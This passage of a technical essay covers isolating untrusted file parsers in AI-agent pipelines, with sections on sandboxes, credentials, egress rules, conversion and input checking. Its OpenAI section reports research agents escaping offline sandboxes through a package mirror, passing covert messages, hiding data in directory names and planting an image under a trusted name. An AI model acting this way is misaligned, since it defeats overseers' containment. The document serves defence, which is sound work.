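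CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws two days after the disclosure. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft had seen only limited exploitation, mostly tests of the published demonstration code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw has a severity score of 7.8 and is fixed in kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0.

Many Linux distributions had no fix ready at first, so Docker tried to block the attack with its default system-call filter. An older system call could also reach the same kernel feature, and the filter could not read that call's arguments. Docker blocked the older call completely in version 29.4.2, which cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 restored the call and used AppArmor and SELinux to block the feature instead. Machines without either module were still exposed through the older call until they received a new kernel.

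Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026), a series of security bulletins for its Kubernetes service, covered Copy Fail and two more sets of kernel flaws that break container isolation, DirtyFrag and Fragnesia, within two weeks. The service's default filter blocked one of the two DirtyFrag attacks, so filters are worth having. But the bulletins call such flaws "very common" and advise customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary. AWS takes the same position in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025).

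A supplier would need to exploit two flaws to reach the host, one in the PDF library and one in the kernel. That makes the attack harder, but not by much on a machine whose administrator has delayed updating both.

### Compartments inside a process

A program can also confine one library without starting another process if the library is compiled to WebAssembly, a format for compiled code that web browsers support. A C library compiled this way can read and write only the block of memory set aside for it, and can call only the functions that the surrounding program provides. If a decoder writes past the end of an image, it may damage its own data but can't reach a password elsewhere in the process.

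RLBox is a set of programming tools for sandboxing existing C and C++ libraries. Researchers developed it with Mozilla, and Firefox uses it for several libraries, including those for fonts, spell-checking and XML. RLBox marks every value the library returns as untrusted, and the surrounding program won't compile until the programmer writes code to check those values. This guards against using the library's output unchecked, which is also a risk when a parser runs in a separate process.

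The library shares a process and processor time with the rest of the program, but it can't make its own system calls, so kernel flaws are much harder to reach from a compartment than from a container. However, the compartment's isolation depends on the compiler and the few functions the program provides to the library, and a mistake in either lets an attacker into the process that holds the keys.

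The compartment doesn't require starting a new process or machine. Its main drawback is slower code, because it has to keep every memory access within bounds. A developer also has to recompile each library and adapt the code that calls it. This is practical for a fixed pipeline with one troublesome image decoder, but not for an office suite or for whatever software an agent decides to install.

### Why Python can't confine Python

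Agent developers often want to run Python code that a model has written, and they may be tempted to run it in the agent's own process with the dangerous functions removed. For example, a restricted interpreter might block `open` and `import` but still allow arithmetic and text handling.

Python once had such a mode, in a module called `rexec`. Its developers disabled the module in version 2.3, released in 2003, because of security holes they could not readily fix, and later removed it. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried again with a project called pysandbox but abandoned it in 2013 as broken by design.

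These attempts failed for the same reason that Jinja2's sandbox has needed repeated repairs. Code that has lost the name `open` can often still reach the function through the links between Python's objects. Blocking enough of these links to be safe also breaks a lot of ordinary Python code.

Restrictions enforced inside Python also don't apply to native code, so a memory error in a C decoder could overwrite whatever the interpreter uses to enforce them.

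Code in a Python sandbox can access everything by default, so the sandbox's developers have to find and block whatever it shouldn't reach. WebAssembly avoids this problem because its code can access only what the host program supplies. A restricted Python interpreter may still catch a model's accidental errors, but stopping an attacker requires a boundary outside the Python process.

### gVisor: a second kernel in ordinary software

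gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, puts a substitute kernel between a container and the real one. When a program in the container opens a file or starts another process, gVisor handles the system call itself. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains that this substitute covers processes, memory, networking and files, so the host's kernel is isolated from the program.

gVisor still needs the host's kernel for some of its work, but it runs behind a restrictive system-call filter of its own. An attacker would normally have to exploit gVisor first and then find a kernel flaw behind the few calls left. Google Cloud reports that Copy Fail, DirtyFrag and Fragnesia did not affect containers in GKE Sandbox, its version of gVisor.

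Software that sets up a sandbox also parses input, and it does so outside the sandbox. In June 2026, GKE Sandbox did not protect against some flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on each machine. Two of them, CVE-2026-53488 and CVE-2026-53492, could let an attacker interfere with the host through a container's settings, which containerd acted on before gVisor started. The attacker needed permission to create containers in the cluster, so someone who could only supply a PDF could not exploit these two flaws, but an agent with that permission might do so on someone's behalf.

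gVisor has no separate operating system to boot, so it starts about as fast as an ordinary process. Its main running cost is intercepting system calls. Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 study that measured system calls at 2 to 11 times their normal time, and acknowledges that gVisor has improved since. This slows some programs much more than others. gVisor's *Production guide* expects databases and other programs that constantly read and write data to suffer, but expects little or no overhead for work limited by the processor, including data pipelines.

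The payments company Ant reported on the project's website that overhead in real use was below 1% for 70% of its applications and below 3% for another 25% (gVisor, 2021). Ant had done a lot of tuning, so other companies may see higher overhead at first.

gVisor's own benchmarks are less useful. Junior (2026) asked in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* why their disk measurements did not match the published ones. Someone replied that the published measurements were about six years old and came from a slower method of intercepting calls. A company should measure gVisor's performance on the company's own files.

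### Firecracker: a small virtual machine for each job

A virtual machine runs its own kernel and relies on the processor's hardware to keep it apart from the host. Amazon's cloud division chose virtual machines for Lambda, its service for running customers' programs, because containers don't provide "strong isolation between customers", according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Ordinary virtual machines were too slow for some features customers wanted, so the company built Firecracker. The conference paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes its design.

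Firecracker is fast because it leaves out most of the hardware that a virtual machine normally emulates. AWS lists only a network device, a disk, and a keyboard whose single button resets the machine. Emulating less also leaves an attacker with less code to exploit, and most of that code is in Rust. An attacker has to find a flaw in the host's hardware, the part of its kernel that runs virtual machines, or the Firecracker process to escape.

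Copy Fail shows the benefit of a separate kernel. E2B, a company that rents sandboxes for agents, says an attack using the flaw could not spread between its customers because each sandbox is a Firecracker virtual machine with its own kernel and its own copies of files in memory. E2B is describing its own product, but the reasoning is sound. An attacker might still gain full control inside one virtual machine, and in the invoice pipeline that machine would contain one supplier's PDF.

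A Firecracker virtual machine starts in less than 125 milliseconds on the server AWS tested. Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* adds that each machine needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory, that one host can create 150 machines a second, and that programs run about 2% to 8% slower than directly on the hardware. Disk-heavy work can slow down more. The design AWS describes does not support graphics processors, so an OCR engine that needs one would have to run elsewhere.

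### One job per worker

Even a strong sandbox can become dangerous if it processes files from many strangers. Suppose a supplier exploits the PDF library in a parser that runs in the same virtual machine for a month. The supplier's code never escapes the virtual machine, but it can read every later invoice that arrives there and change the bank details in the text the parser returns. The accounts agent then receives false data about other suppliers, even though no key has leaked and no boundary has failed.

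A disposable worker handles one job. Before anyone else's invoice arrives, the operator's software destroys the worker, along with the supplier's code, and starts the next job from a clean image.

This also removes hazards that don't depend on a memory error. A file planted by one archive can't later complete the pdfminer.six pickle attack. Code that Transformers saved to disk, even though the user refused to run it, is gone before the next load. The scheduled tasks that attackers set up on some data agents also disappear, as does any outdated library the agent installed to get one job working.

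The operator has to destroy everything the job could have changed. An attack such as Copy Fail alters copies of files in the host's memory, and later containers may use those copies, so deleting the container is not enough. Deleting a Firecracker virtual machine discards its kernel and memory too. If the workers are ordinary containers, the operator should also replace the host machines regularly.

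Some services save a snapshot of a running sandbox and restore it later to avoid start-up delays, and gVisor advertises resuming idle sandboxes in milliseconds. A snapshot taken after a job may preserve an attacker's code, so a clean starting point is one taken before any outside file arrives. Workers restored from the same snapshot also start with the same memory layout, which makes ASLR less useful against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

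A disposable worker doesn't protect the job it is running. Each new worker also has the same flaws, so a sender can keep trying to exploit them. An agent's shell usually has to last for a whole task, because later steps depend on files from earlier ones. The operator can still destroy the shell's machine after each task and open each outside file in a separate, shorter-lived worker.

### What this costs

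Judging by start-up times, the accounts agent could use a new virtual machine for every file, despite the common objection that this is too slow or expensive. At 125 milliseconds each, the machines for 10,000 invoices a day would take about 21 minutes in total to start, spread across however many run in parallel. One host that creates 150 machines a second could start all 10,000 in just over a minute if it had enough memory.

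These figures cover only the bare machine. Loading Python, a PDF library and an OCR engine takes longer, and each worker needs memory for all of them on top of Firecracker's 5 MiB. Starting a few workers in advance hides most of the delay. An invoice agent also waits for a language model and often for a person's approval, so people are unlikely to notice an extra fraction of a second.

Building and maintaining the system is a more serious burden. Someone has to move files in and out of the sandbox, keep its images and kernels up to date, and find out why a library fails when it can't open its usual files. A small company may be better off renting sandboxes, though it then has to trust the provider with its invoices. gVisor is often an easier first step for a company that already uses containers, because it needs no special hardware and runs the same images.

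Even 125 milliseconds per file is too much for a service that makes thumbnails of thousands of small pictures a second, so an in-process compartment around the image decoder suits it better. The service could also give each sender their own worker and destroy it after a batch, so that a malicious sender could interfere only with their own pictures.

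## Taking credentials and network access away from the worker

Suppose a supplier's PDF exploits a flaw in the library that parses it and runs the supplier's code on the accounts agent's worker. The code can read, log in to and connect to whatever the worker can. On an ordinary cloud worker, that is often enough to reach the company's other systems without escaping the sandbox. An operator can list this access in advance and remove most of it without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

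### Secrets in variables and files

Programmers often give a program its credentials through environment variables, because this takes one line of configuration. Any code in the process can read all of them, and a malicious file can expose them just by getting a parser to open the wrong path. Delinea, which sells access controls, analyzed July's Hugging Face intrusion in *Every credential was a read* (2026). It points out that environment variables have no access rules, no record of who read them and no expiry date. The variables on Hugging Face's dataset worker included AWS keys and a fixed password for an internal database.

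An operator can put the secrets in files instead and mount only the files that a container needs. Child processes then don't inherit every key, and each file can have its own permissions. But a compromised parser can still open any file that its account can read. A secrets manager, which supplies keys over the network on request, has a similar limit, because the worker must hold a credential to make the request and an intruder can use that credential too.

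Splitting the PDF stage avoids both limits, because the coordinator does the work that needs keys and the parser holds none.

### Credentials for a single job

Some parsers have to fetch their own input, for example when it is a very large dataset in cloud storage. The coordinator can then request temporary credentials that allow only reading that dataset and writing one result.

Operators limit credentials to an application more often than to a single job. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a guide for its Kubernetes service, recommends a separate role (a named set of permissions) for each application. This keeps an intruder who takes over the PDF parser away from the payments program's data. But the parser's role has to allow access to every invoice, so one malicious invoice could still expose all the others.

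Expiry dates on credentials give only limited protection. AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, according to Delinea, and an attacker can do a lot in that time. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed in May 2026. An attacker, apparently using an AI agent, took two cloud credentials from a notebook server and then stole a database, all in under an hour. If a worker can renew its own credentials, an intruder can also get new ones for as long as the worker runs, so short-lived credentials work best when the worker is short-lived too. A stolen signing key is worse because the thief can issue valid credentials at will, so no parser should have access to one.

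Narrow permissions and network restrictions work however fast the attacker is, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. Delinea, drawing on Hugging Face's published timeline, reports that the intruder obtained the cloud credentials of a machine in the cluster, but the machine's role denied every attempt to change cloud resources. These attempts were only trial requests, which test whether a change would be allowed. Permissions also blocked 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster keys, and a private link with a list of approved addresses kept the main production database out of reach.

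### The cloud metadata service

AWS released a second version of its metadata service in 2019 because SSRF attackers could get cloud credentials from the first with a simple web request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must now start a session with a PUT request, which websites and browsers seldom use. The service replies with a secret token that the program must include in every later request.

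An attacker who controls only the URL that a loader fetches can't do either step. AWS says the design protects against the vast majority of the real SSRF flaws it analysed, including many that let an attacker add headers to a request. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS would make the new version the default from mid-2024. A machine that still accepts the old version gets little of this protection.

The session requirement doesn't stop code that is already running on the machine, because that code can send the PUT request itself. The session token works only on the machine that requested it, but the cloud credentials obtained with it can work elsewhere. The intruder at Hugging Face used such credentials from two outside hosting providers.

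AWS also lets operators keep the session token from containers that have their own network settings. Every network packet has a "hop limit", a counter that goes down by one each time a machine forwards the packet, and the packet is discarded when the counter reaches zero. If the operator sets the limit to 1 for the reply that contains the token, programs running directly on the machine still receive the reply, but these containers don't, because the machine has to forward it to them.

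Operators can easily miss the hop limit. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that they must set it to 1 as well as require IMDSv2, the new version of the metadata service. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines running Amazon Linux 2023 require the new version by default but have a hop limit of 2 so that containers can use the service. Even a limit of 1 does not block containers that share the host's network, according to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*. Datadog suggests also blocking the service's address with a network rule.

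SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* says that containers on Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean can also reach a metadata service by default, which may expose the machine's cloud and cluster credentials.

A parser never needs the metadata service, so the operator should block its access completely. AWS lets customers turn the service off for a whole machine, which works if the machine only parses files. AWS advises against this on Kubernetes machines because other components depend on the service, so the operator has to block the containers' access instead. Giving a container its own narrow role isn't enough, because the container may still be able to get the machine's broader role from the service. According to Delinea, Hugging Face has blocked access for all its containers since the intrusion.

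### Kubernetes tokens and privileged containers

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods and gives each pod an identity called a service account. By default, it also puts a token for that account in a file inside the pod. Programs in the pod can use the token to send requests to the API server, which controls the cluster. A pod that only runs a PDF parser gets a token too, although the parser doesn't need to contact the API server.

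The default account's token allows little more than reading general information about the API. The danger grows if an administrator gives that account extra permissions for one program, because every pod that doesn't name another account then gets them too.

Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains that administrators can turn off automatic tokens for an account or a single pod. The pod's setting takes precedence, so a careless pod configuration can turn them back on. The tutorial site Baeldung notes that a pod without an automatic token can still contact the API server with credentials from another source, so a parser also needs a network rule that blocks access to the server.

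For programs that do need a token, current versions of Kubernetes issue one that expires and revoke it about a minute after the pod's shutdown period ends, so destroying the worker after each job also cancels its token. However, if an intruder has already exchanged the token for cloud credentials, those credentials remain valid until their own expiry. Administrators can still create tokens that never expire.

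A stolen token is especially dangerous if it permits creating pods. An intruder can use it to request a privileged pod, which has almost full control of the machine it runs on, or one that can access the machine's disk. Admission rules reject requests for either kind of pod, even when the sender is allowed to create ordinary pods.

AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* recommends applying Kubernetes' "baseline" rules to the whole cluster and its stricter "restricted" rules to ordinary programs. Delinea reports that Hugging Face had no rule against privileged pods at the time of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists stricter admission controls among the company's fixes.

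Storage drivers and some other system components need privileged pods, so operators usually exempt them. An intruder who gets a driver's token may be able to use the exemption, so AWS also advises removing any permissions the drivers don't need.

### Default-deny egress

By default, a cloud worker can often connect to any address on the internet. An intruder can use that access to send out stolen data, download tools and receive instructions. Under a default-deny rule, the worker can contact only the addresses on an allowlist. A parser's allowlist can be empty, and if it is, any attempt to connect is a clear warning sign. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) recommends watching data-processing jobs for unexpected contact with metadata services, package registries and internal systems.

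The rule is weaker for a stage that needs to reach a few destinations, because an intruder may be able to use them too. If the allowlist includes a cloud storage service by its domain name, the intruder can upload data to their own account there. On Hugging Face's workers, the intruder's program fetched commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's website and uploaded the results to it. A rule that allowed connections only to that website would not have stopped this.

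Looking up domain names can also leak data. A worker can encode a secret in the name it looks up, and the company's name server will pass the query to the attacker's server. A parser with no network access doesn't need name lookups, so the operator can block them.

The rule must also operate outside the worker, because an intruder with administrative rights could turn off a firewall on the same machine.

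### Transitive access

A worker with no direct internet access may still reach the internet through a shared service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some sandboxes in its test environment had no internet access, but agents in them could install software from Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could connect to the internet to download packages, and the agents exploited flaws in it to send their own requests. OpenAI blocked a known route of attack in early July 2026, but the agents were online again by 8 July.

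Shared services also connect workers that should be separate. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared an Artifactory credential that let them write files as well as read them. Agents used it to leave each other messages, without exploiting any flaw. A shared cache is riskier still if one job can change what another receives. OpenAI found that an agent had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, CVE-2026-66384, to store its own container image under a trusted image's name. There was no evidence that another job ran it.

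An operator can reduce these risks by making the package mirror read-only and giving each job its own credential. Workers can also request packages and images by a cryptographic hash of their contents, so that a substituted file fails the check. The hash must come from outside the mirror, or an intruder could replace both the file and its hash.

These measures do not protect the mirror itself. Artifactory deserialized parts of Ruby packages before checking that it was safe to do so, and agents used the flaw to run code on the mirror. A mirror that parses packages is itself an ingestion pipeline, with internet access and many workers that trust its output. Rapid7 therefore counts package mirrors as part of the security boundary.

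An operator can find transitive routes by listing every service the worker can contact, then every destination those services can contact, and continuing until the list stops growing. For the invoice parser, the list might include a queue, a name server and a log collector. A log collector with the Log4Shell flaw would be one such route, because text from an offline worker could make the collector contact an outside server.

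### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI first responded in July by requiring a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected research environment and denying all outbound access. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. The design it announced in August allows some access again under tighter controls.

High-risk or untrusted model code must now run in virtual-machine sandboxes with two independent layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so an intruder who defeats the first still faces the second. In July, after an agent had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, OpenAI's network controls still blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet, but it then got out through Artifactory.

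To close such routes, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through other services. They can get web content only from a caching service, and only if a task needs it. Other research workloads need case-by-case approval to use this service, including to fetch live pages. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network rules.

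The design sensibly assumes that any single layer may fail. Its weakest point may be the caching service, which is still a shared program that processes requests from untrusted code. The two network layers are independent only if no single flaw or administrator account can change both. OpenAI said parts of the work were still under way in August, and it plans to use its own models to attack the controls regularly.

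Better-behaved models would reduce the need for some of these restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, running the models with the instructions and software from its commercial products made them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But OT-ISAC, a group that shares security information among industrial operators, warns that such safeguards do not replace network isolation, separate credentials and controls on outbound traffic.

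### The same worker with less authority

Suppose the supplier takes over the PDF library on two workers. The first has the usual credentials and network access. The second has only the invoice, already open, and an output channel it can't read from. The channel accepts one result up to a fixed size and then closes.

| What the supplier tries | Usual worker | Worker with one file and one output |
|---|---|---|
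| Read keys from variables and files | Gets the mailbox token, model key and database password | Finds none |
| Request the machine's cloud credentials | Often succeeds | Has no network connection |
| Send requests to the Kubernetes API | Can use whatever the pod's token permits | Has no token or connection |
| Tamper with later jobs through a shared cache | Succeeds if the cache accepts changes | Has no access to a cache |
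| Send data out | Can contact any address | Can only put data in the result |
| Falsify the text of this invoice | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row matters less for the invoice than for a file with several authors, such as an email thread that includes a customer's order. The supplier wrote the invoice and could have put false text in it anyway.

The second worker also makes the attack harder, because the supplier can't send it further instructions. The PDF has to contain the whole attack, which must work without feedback like vLLM's error messages unless the company returns part of the result to the supplier.

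The supplier can still waste processor time, attack the sandbox or send the coordinator a malicious result. The coordinator must therefore limit the parser's running time as well as check its reply. If the worker is on another machine, the coordinator may have to give it a temporary upload address in cloud storage instead of a direct channel. The network must then block every other destination, and the storage service must refuse to overwrite an existing result.

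### A fetch stage that parses nothing

Pipelines have to download web pages, source code and packages, but the worker that parses them can still be offline. A separate fetcher can download each file up to a size limit, calculate its hash and store it unopened. The offline worker then parses the stored copy.

The fetcher still has to handle encryption, web headers and redirects, and it needs the address checks that protect against SSRF. But it doesn't unpack archives, render pages or extract text, so an attacker can't exploit flaws in the code for those tasks through the fetcher. In the invoice pipeline, the fetcher would hold the mailbox token and save each message unchanged, and the offline worker would decode the attachments.

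Packages are harder because each one can depend on others, and a program has to read the package's metadata to find out which. For a fixed pipeline, developers can identify the dependencies in advance and record the exact versions and hashes of all packages in a lock file. The fetcher then downloads only the files listed there. Installing a package may run its code, so installation also belongs in an offline sandbox.

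An agent that chooses packages as it works can send the fetcher a name and version for each one. It can hide data in these requests to get it out, as agents at OpenAI hid messages in directory names. The fetcher should therefore accept only packages already in an approved index, and limit how many an agent can request. These restrictions slow the agent down and will sometimes block a package it needs.

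A web crawler has to alternate between fetching and parsing, because it finds new addresses in the pages it has already downloaded. A compromised parser could hide data in the addresses it returns. A parser that is given only one public page has no secrets to leak this way, so the operator should keep private documents out of the workers that parse crawled pages.

Interactive browsing doesn't fit this design because a browser has to run a page's code and fetch more data while the page is open. The operator can instead give the browser internet access but no keys and no connection to the internal network. If a site requires a login, the browser has to hold a credential for it. The operator can limit what an intruder could do with that credential by creating an account for the task with few permissions.

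## Converting and checking data before anything trusts it

Even a parser with no keys and no network connection can return a malicious result, so the program that receives the result has to check it. Checking is much easier if the result is in a simple format. A pipeline can therefore convert each complex file into a simple one inside a disposable worker, then check the simple file outside that worker.

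### Transform, transfer, verify

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2018) recommended this approach in *Pattern: Safely Importing Data*, which sets out three steps for organizations that bring outside files onto sensitive networks.

The *transform* step happens on the untrusted side, where a converter opens the file and writes its contents in a simpler format. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from the converter vendor Glasswall, gives the examples of turning documents into XML and images into bitmaps. The converter runs all the risky parsing code, so its operator should assume that a malicious file will eventually take it over.

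In the *transfer* step, the simple file crosses to the trusted side over a one-way link. A data diode is a hardware device that enforces the one-way flow. The sender also ends the original email or web connection and sends the contents over a much simpler protocol, so malformed network traffic doesn't cross either.

The *verify* step checks the simple file's structure and then its values before any application opens it. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a commercial version that uses a hardware chip to check the structure and drops any data that fails.

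Conversion comes before verification because a program has to parse a PDF to verify it, so a company that verified first would need the same risky code on the trusted side. The company also has to check the simple file on a different machine from the converter, because an intruder on the converter's machine could turn off the check or alter the file afterwards.

A malicious PDF crosses a one-way link as easily as a safe one. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries, rejects designs in which untrusted content passes through a diode and software on the trusted side then parses it to make it safe. The link helps because an intruder on the converter gets no replies, so they can't test inputs on the verifier or pull data out of the trusted network.

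The NCSC is now replacing the 2018 pattern. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones. Template designs are still to come, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The guidance is for organizations that expect targeted attacks using unknown flaws, and the NCSC gives AI-enabled discovery of flaws as one reason for the revision.

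Most companies will not buy special hardware to read invoices. They can keep the same order in software by converting each invoice in a disposable virtual machine, sending the output through a channel that the machine can't read from, and checking it with a small verifier written in a memory-safe language. This falls short of the NCSC's standard, under which at least the structural check should happen in hardware, but it is far better than parsing the PDF on a machine that holds the company's keys.

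### Dangerzone's photocopies

Dangerzone is a free desktop program for journalists and others who have to open documents from strangers. Micah Lee, a journalist and security engineer, first developed it, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation took over in 2022.

According to its project page, Dangerzone uses a sandbox to convert the document to a PDF, if it isn't one already, and then turn each page into raw pixels, a list of red, green and blue values. It then builds a new PDF from only those pixels. The foundation calls the result a "virtual photocopy".

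Raw pixels are about as simple as a format can be. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high, and each pixel takes three bytes, so the page must be exactly 6,524,880 bytes long. A receiver can reject any other length. It doesn't need to check the values, because every possible byte is a valid amount of color. An attacker who takes over the renderer can draw anything on the page, but cannot pass on a font, a script or a compressed stream.

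The sandbox was originally an ordinary container. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) describes how the developers later added gVisor to reduce the renderer's access to the host's kernel. They also changed where the new PDF is built. The 2024 project page describes building it in a second sandbox, while FeedBagel's *Dangerzone* describes a version that builds it outside any sandbox. Building it outside is reasonable for data this simple, as long as the code handling the data stays simple too.

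### What a photocopy loses

Conversion replaces a spreadsheet's formulas with the numbers they last produced and stops links from working. It also removes comments, hidden sheets and digital signatures. Nobody can search or copy the text until an OCR engine has recognized it again.

Some electronic invoices include a machine-readable XML copy of the invoice inside the PDF. Converting the PDF to images discards this copy, which may be the worst loss for an accounts agent. The agent then has to rely on OCR, which can misread a digit in the amount or the account number. The company can catch some of these errors by checking that the line items add up to the total and by validating the check digits in international bank account numbers.

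### Dangerzone's security audit

Include Security audited Dangerzone over 12 days in December 2023, with funding from the Open Technology Fund. According to the company's *OTF 2023 Q4 Dangerzone Final Report* (2024), the audit covered the application, its architecture and its website. The auditors found three low risks, seven informational findings, and no critical, high or medium risks. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit* lists all ten findings.

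Two of the low risks were settings that could be stricter, one in the Mac application and one in LibreOffice, the office suite that opens some documents in the sandbox. The third was outdated encryption on the website, which the developers fixed during the audit.

The informational findings are more relevant to an ingestion pipeline. One was that the sandbox contained outdated libraries, which the developers replaced in version 0.5.1. The developers assume that attackers will eventually get into Dangerzone's sandbox, but keeping its libraries current makes this harder. Another was a possible attack through the OCR engine. Pixels are harmless to a program that only copies them, but an OCR engine runs complicated code on an image the attacker chose. A pipeline should therefore run OCR in a disposable worker too, and accept only plain text from it.

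The audit is good evidence for the design, though 12 days is short and the work predates gVisor's addition.

### Rebuilding a file instead of photographing it

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software extracts the parts of a file that it can parse and writes them into a new file of the same type, leaving out macros and anything else its policy forbids. The recipient of a spreadsheet still gets one they can edit, rather than a static copy. Everfox's software processes embedded files the same way and removes any that it can't extract.

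Deep Secure's *Enabling Government to Safely Import Public Data* (2020) describes a government authority that used content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) on a website where people upload documents for benefit claims. The service converted each upload, verified the new file and discarded the original. Conversion cannot remove all risk, although Deep Secure, which sold the service, calls the results "100% risk-free". The rebuilt file is still complex, so the program that opens it needs a full parser, which may have a flaw that a valid file can trigger.

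Vendors also treat damaged files differently. Glasswall repairs invalid structures, while Everfox's product refuses any file that doesn't parse as one of the expected types. Refusal is safer because a repair is a guess about what the sender meant, but it also blocks slightly faulty PDFs from honest suppliers. An agent that only reads invoices can avoid the problem by using page images. CDR makes more sense for an agent that has to review spreadsheet formulas.

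Even a converter for plain documents needs a sandbox. Pandoc converts between dozens of text formats, and its *A note on security* warns that several of them let a document include other files, which an attacker could use to read files on the machine. Pandoc's sandbox option prevents this but covers only Pandoc's own reading and writing code. If a user has Pandoc produce PDFs with the outside program wkhtmltopdf, raw HTML in the document can exploit an SSRF flaw in that program (CVE-2022-35583).

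### Recognizing the whole input first

Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec) have a more general explanation of why simple formats are safer. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, whose grammar defines exactly which inputs belong to it. The code that checks whether an input belongs is called a recognizer. Their main rule, from LangSec's list of slogans, is "Full Recognition Before Processing!"

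Many programs break this rule by scattering their checks among code that is already acting on the data. LangSec researchers call this a shotgun parser. Suppose an accounting program reads a file of 500 invoices and books each one as it goes. If row 312 is malformed, the program has already booked 311 invoices and must recover from a state its programmer may never have tested. If it had checked the whole file first, it would have rejected the file before booking any invoices.

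The rule is practical only if the grammar is simple. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Agent Communications Vault's summary of a LangSec paper on common input errors, recommends a grammar no more complex than "deterministic context-free". A recognizer for such a grammar reads the input once from start to finish and keeps a stack of unclosed brackets, which is enough for JSON's nested lists. A PDF is far more complicated, with tables of byte positions for the parser to jump to and lengths that must match the data that follows.

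For some formats, recognition is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly decide whether every possible file is valid. LANGSEC's *The Tower of Babel* argues that no amount of checking or testing will secure a program that reads such a format. This is the theoretical argument for transforming a file before verifying it.

A grammar covers only the form of the data. A valid HDF5 file can still refer to a local file, and a valid invoice can still be fraudulent, so the values need checking as well.

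### Checking a feed of invoices

Suppose a large supplier sends a daily JSON file instead of PDFs. The company can write a schema, a machine-readable description of what the file may contain. The schema might require each invoice to have an eight-digit vendor number, a date, a currency from a short list, an amount in whole cents up to some limit, and a description of at most 200 characters. A program then checks each file against the schema and rejects any with other fields, repeated field names or deeper nesting.

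The NCSC calls this a "known good" model because it permits only what the receiver expects. GCSB's *Content Filtering*, part of the New Zealand government's security manual, describes similar checks on numbers, character sets and lengths. On systems classified Confidential or above, agencies must block data that fails a content filter's checks, and GCSB recommends the same for all other systems.

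If a JSON field holds a whole PDF encoded as text, a checker that tests only the field's length and characters will accept it. The NCSC advises decoding such values and checking their contents. In this pipeline, the decoded PDF should go back to the converter.

A good schema can also rule out dangerous values. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* describes a hypothetical AI system that sends settings to a factory. If the file gives a temperature as a percentage of the safe range instead of in degrees, every value the schema allows is safe. The invoice feed can similarly leave out bank account numbers, which the company already has in its vendor records. Waterfall concedes that most buyers have to accept whatever format their software vendors provide.

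CSV needs stricter rules than JSON because it has no data types and programs handle its details differently. Some separate columns with commas and others with semicolons, and "1,234" means 1234 in an American file but 1.234 in a German one. The company has to specify the character encoding, separator, quoting, columns and number format before it can check whether a CSV file is valid.

### When two parsers disagree about a file

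A check applies only to the checker's interpretation of a file. In CSV, a field in quotation marks can contain a line break. If the checker starts a new row at every line break and the accounting program doesn't, the two can assign the same text to different rows and columns. The checker may then approve text as a harmless description when the accounting program reads it as an amount. A spreadsheet program can also treat a cell as a formula when the checker read it as text.

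Android's Master Key flaw, one of the cases in the LangSec paper, came from this kind of disagreement. An Android app is a digitally signed ZIP archive, and in 2013 researchers found that an archive could contain two files with the same name. Android checked the signature on one copy and installed the other, so an attacker could change an app without invalidating its signature.

According to Agent Communications Vault's *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, the LangSec remedy is to use the same recognizer at both ends. That is difficult when different companies wrote the programs at each end. The checker can instead write the values it parsed to a new file, in one fixed style, and pass on only that file, much as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend for tool calls. This is especially useful when the agent has a shell, because it may open the file with any parser.

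### Listing references without following them

Some tasks require the agent to examine a file's original structure, which conversion would destroy. In those cases, the operator should at least check whether the file refers to anything outside itself. Heber recommends that inspection services identify such references without accessing them.

An inspector reads the description of each reference without fetching its target. For an archive, it reads the list of entries and the targets of any links but extracts nothing. For XML, it turns off external entities before parsing and rejects documents that define any. Modern Word and Excel files are ZIP archives that list their links in separate XML parts and mark those that point outside the document. An inspector can read these lists without starting an office program.

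Searching the file's raw bytes for web addresses or paths can miss references in a compressed part. The ordinary library for the format may follow a reference as soon as it opens the file, so the inspector should run in an offline worker that contains no other files worth reading. If it follows a reference by mistake, the attempt fails and can be logged as a finding. The inspector's list of references is also untrusted text, so no later program should fetch the addresses on it just to see what they are.

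### Conversion compared with malware scanning

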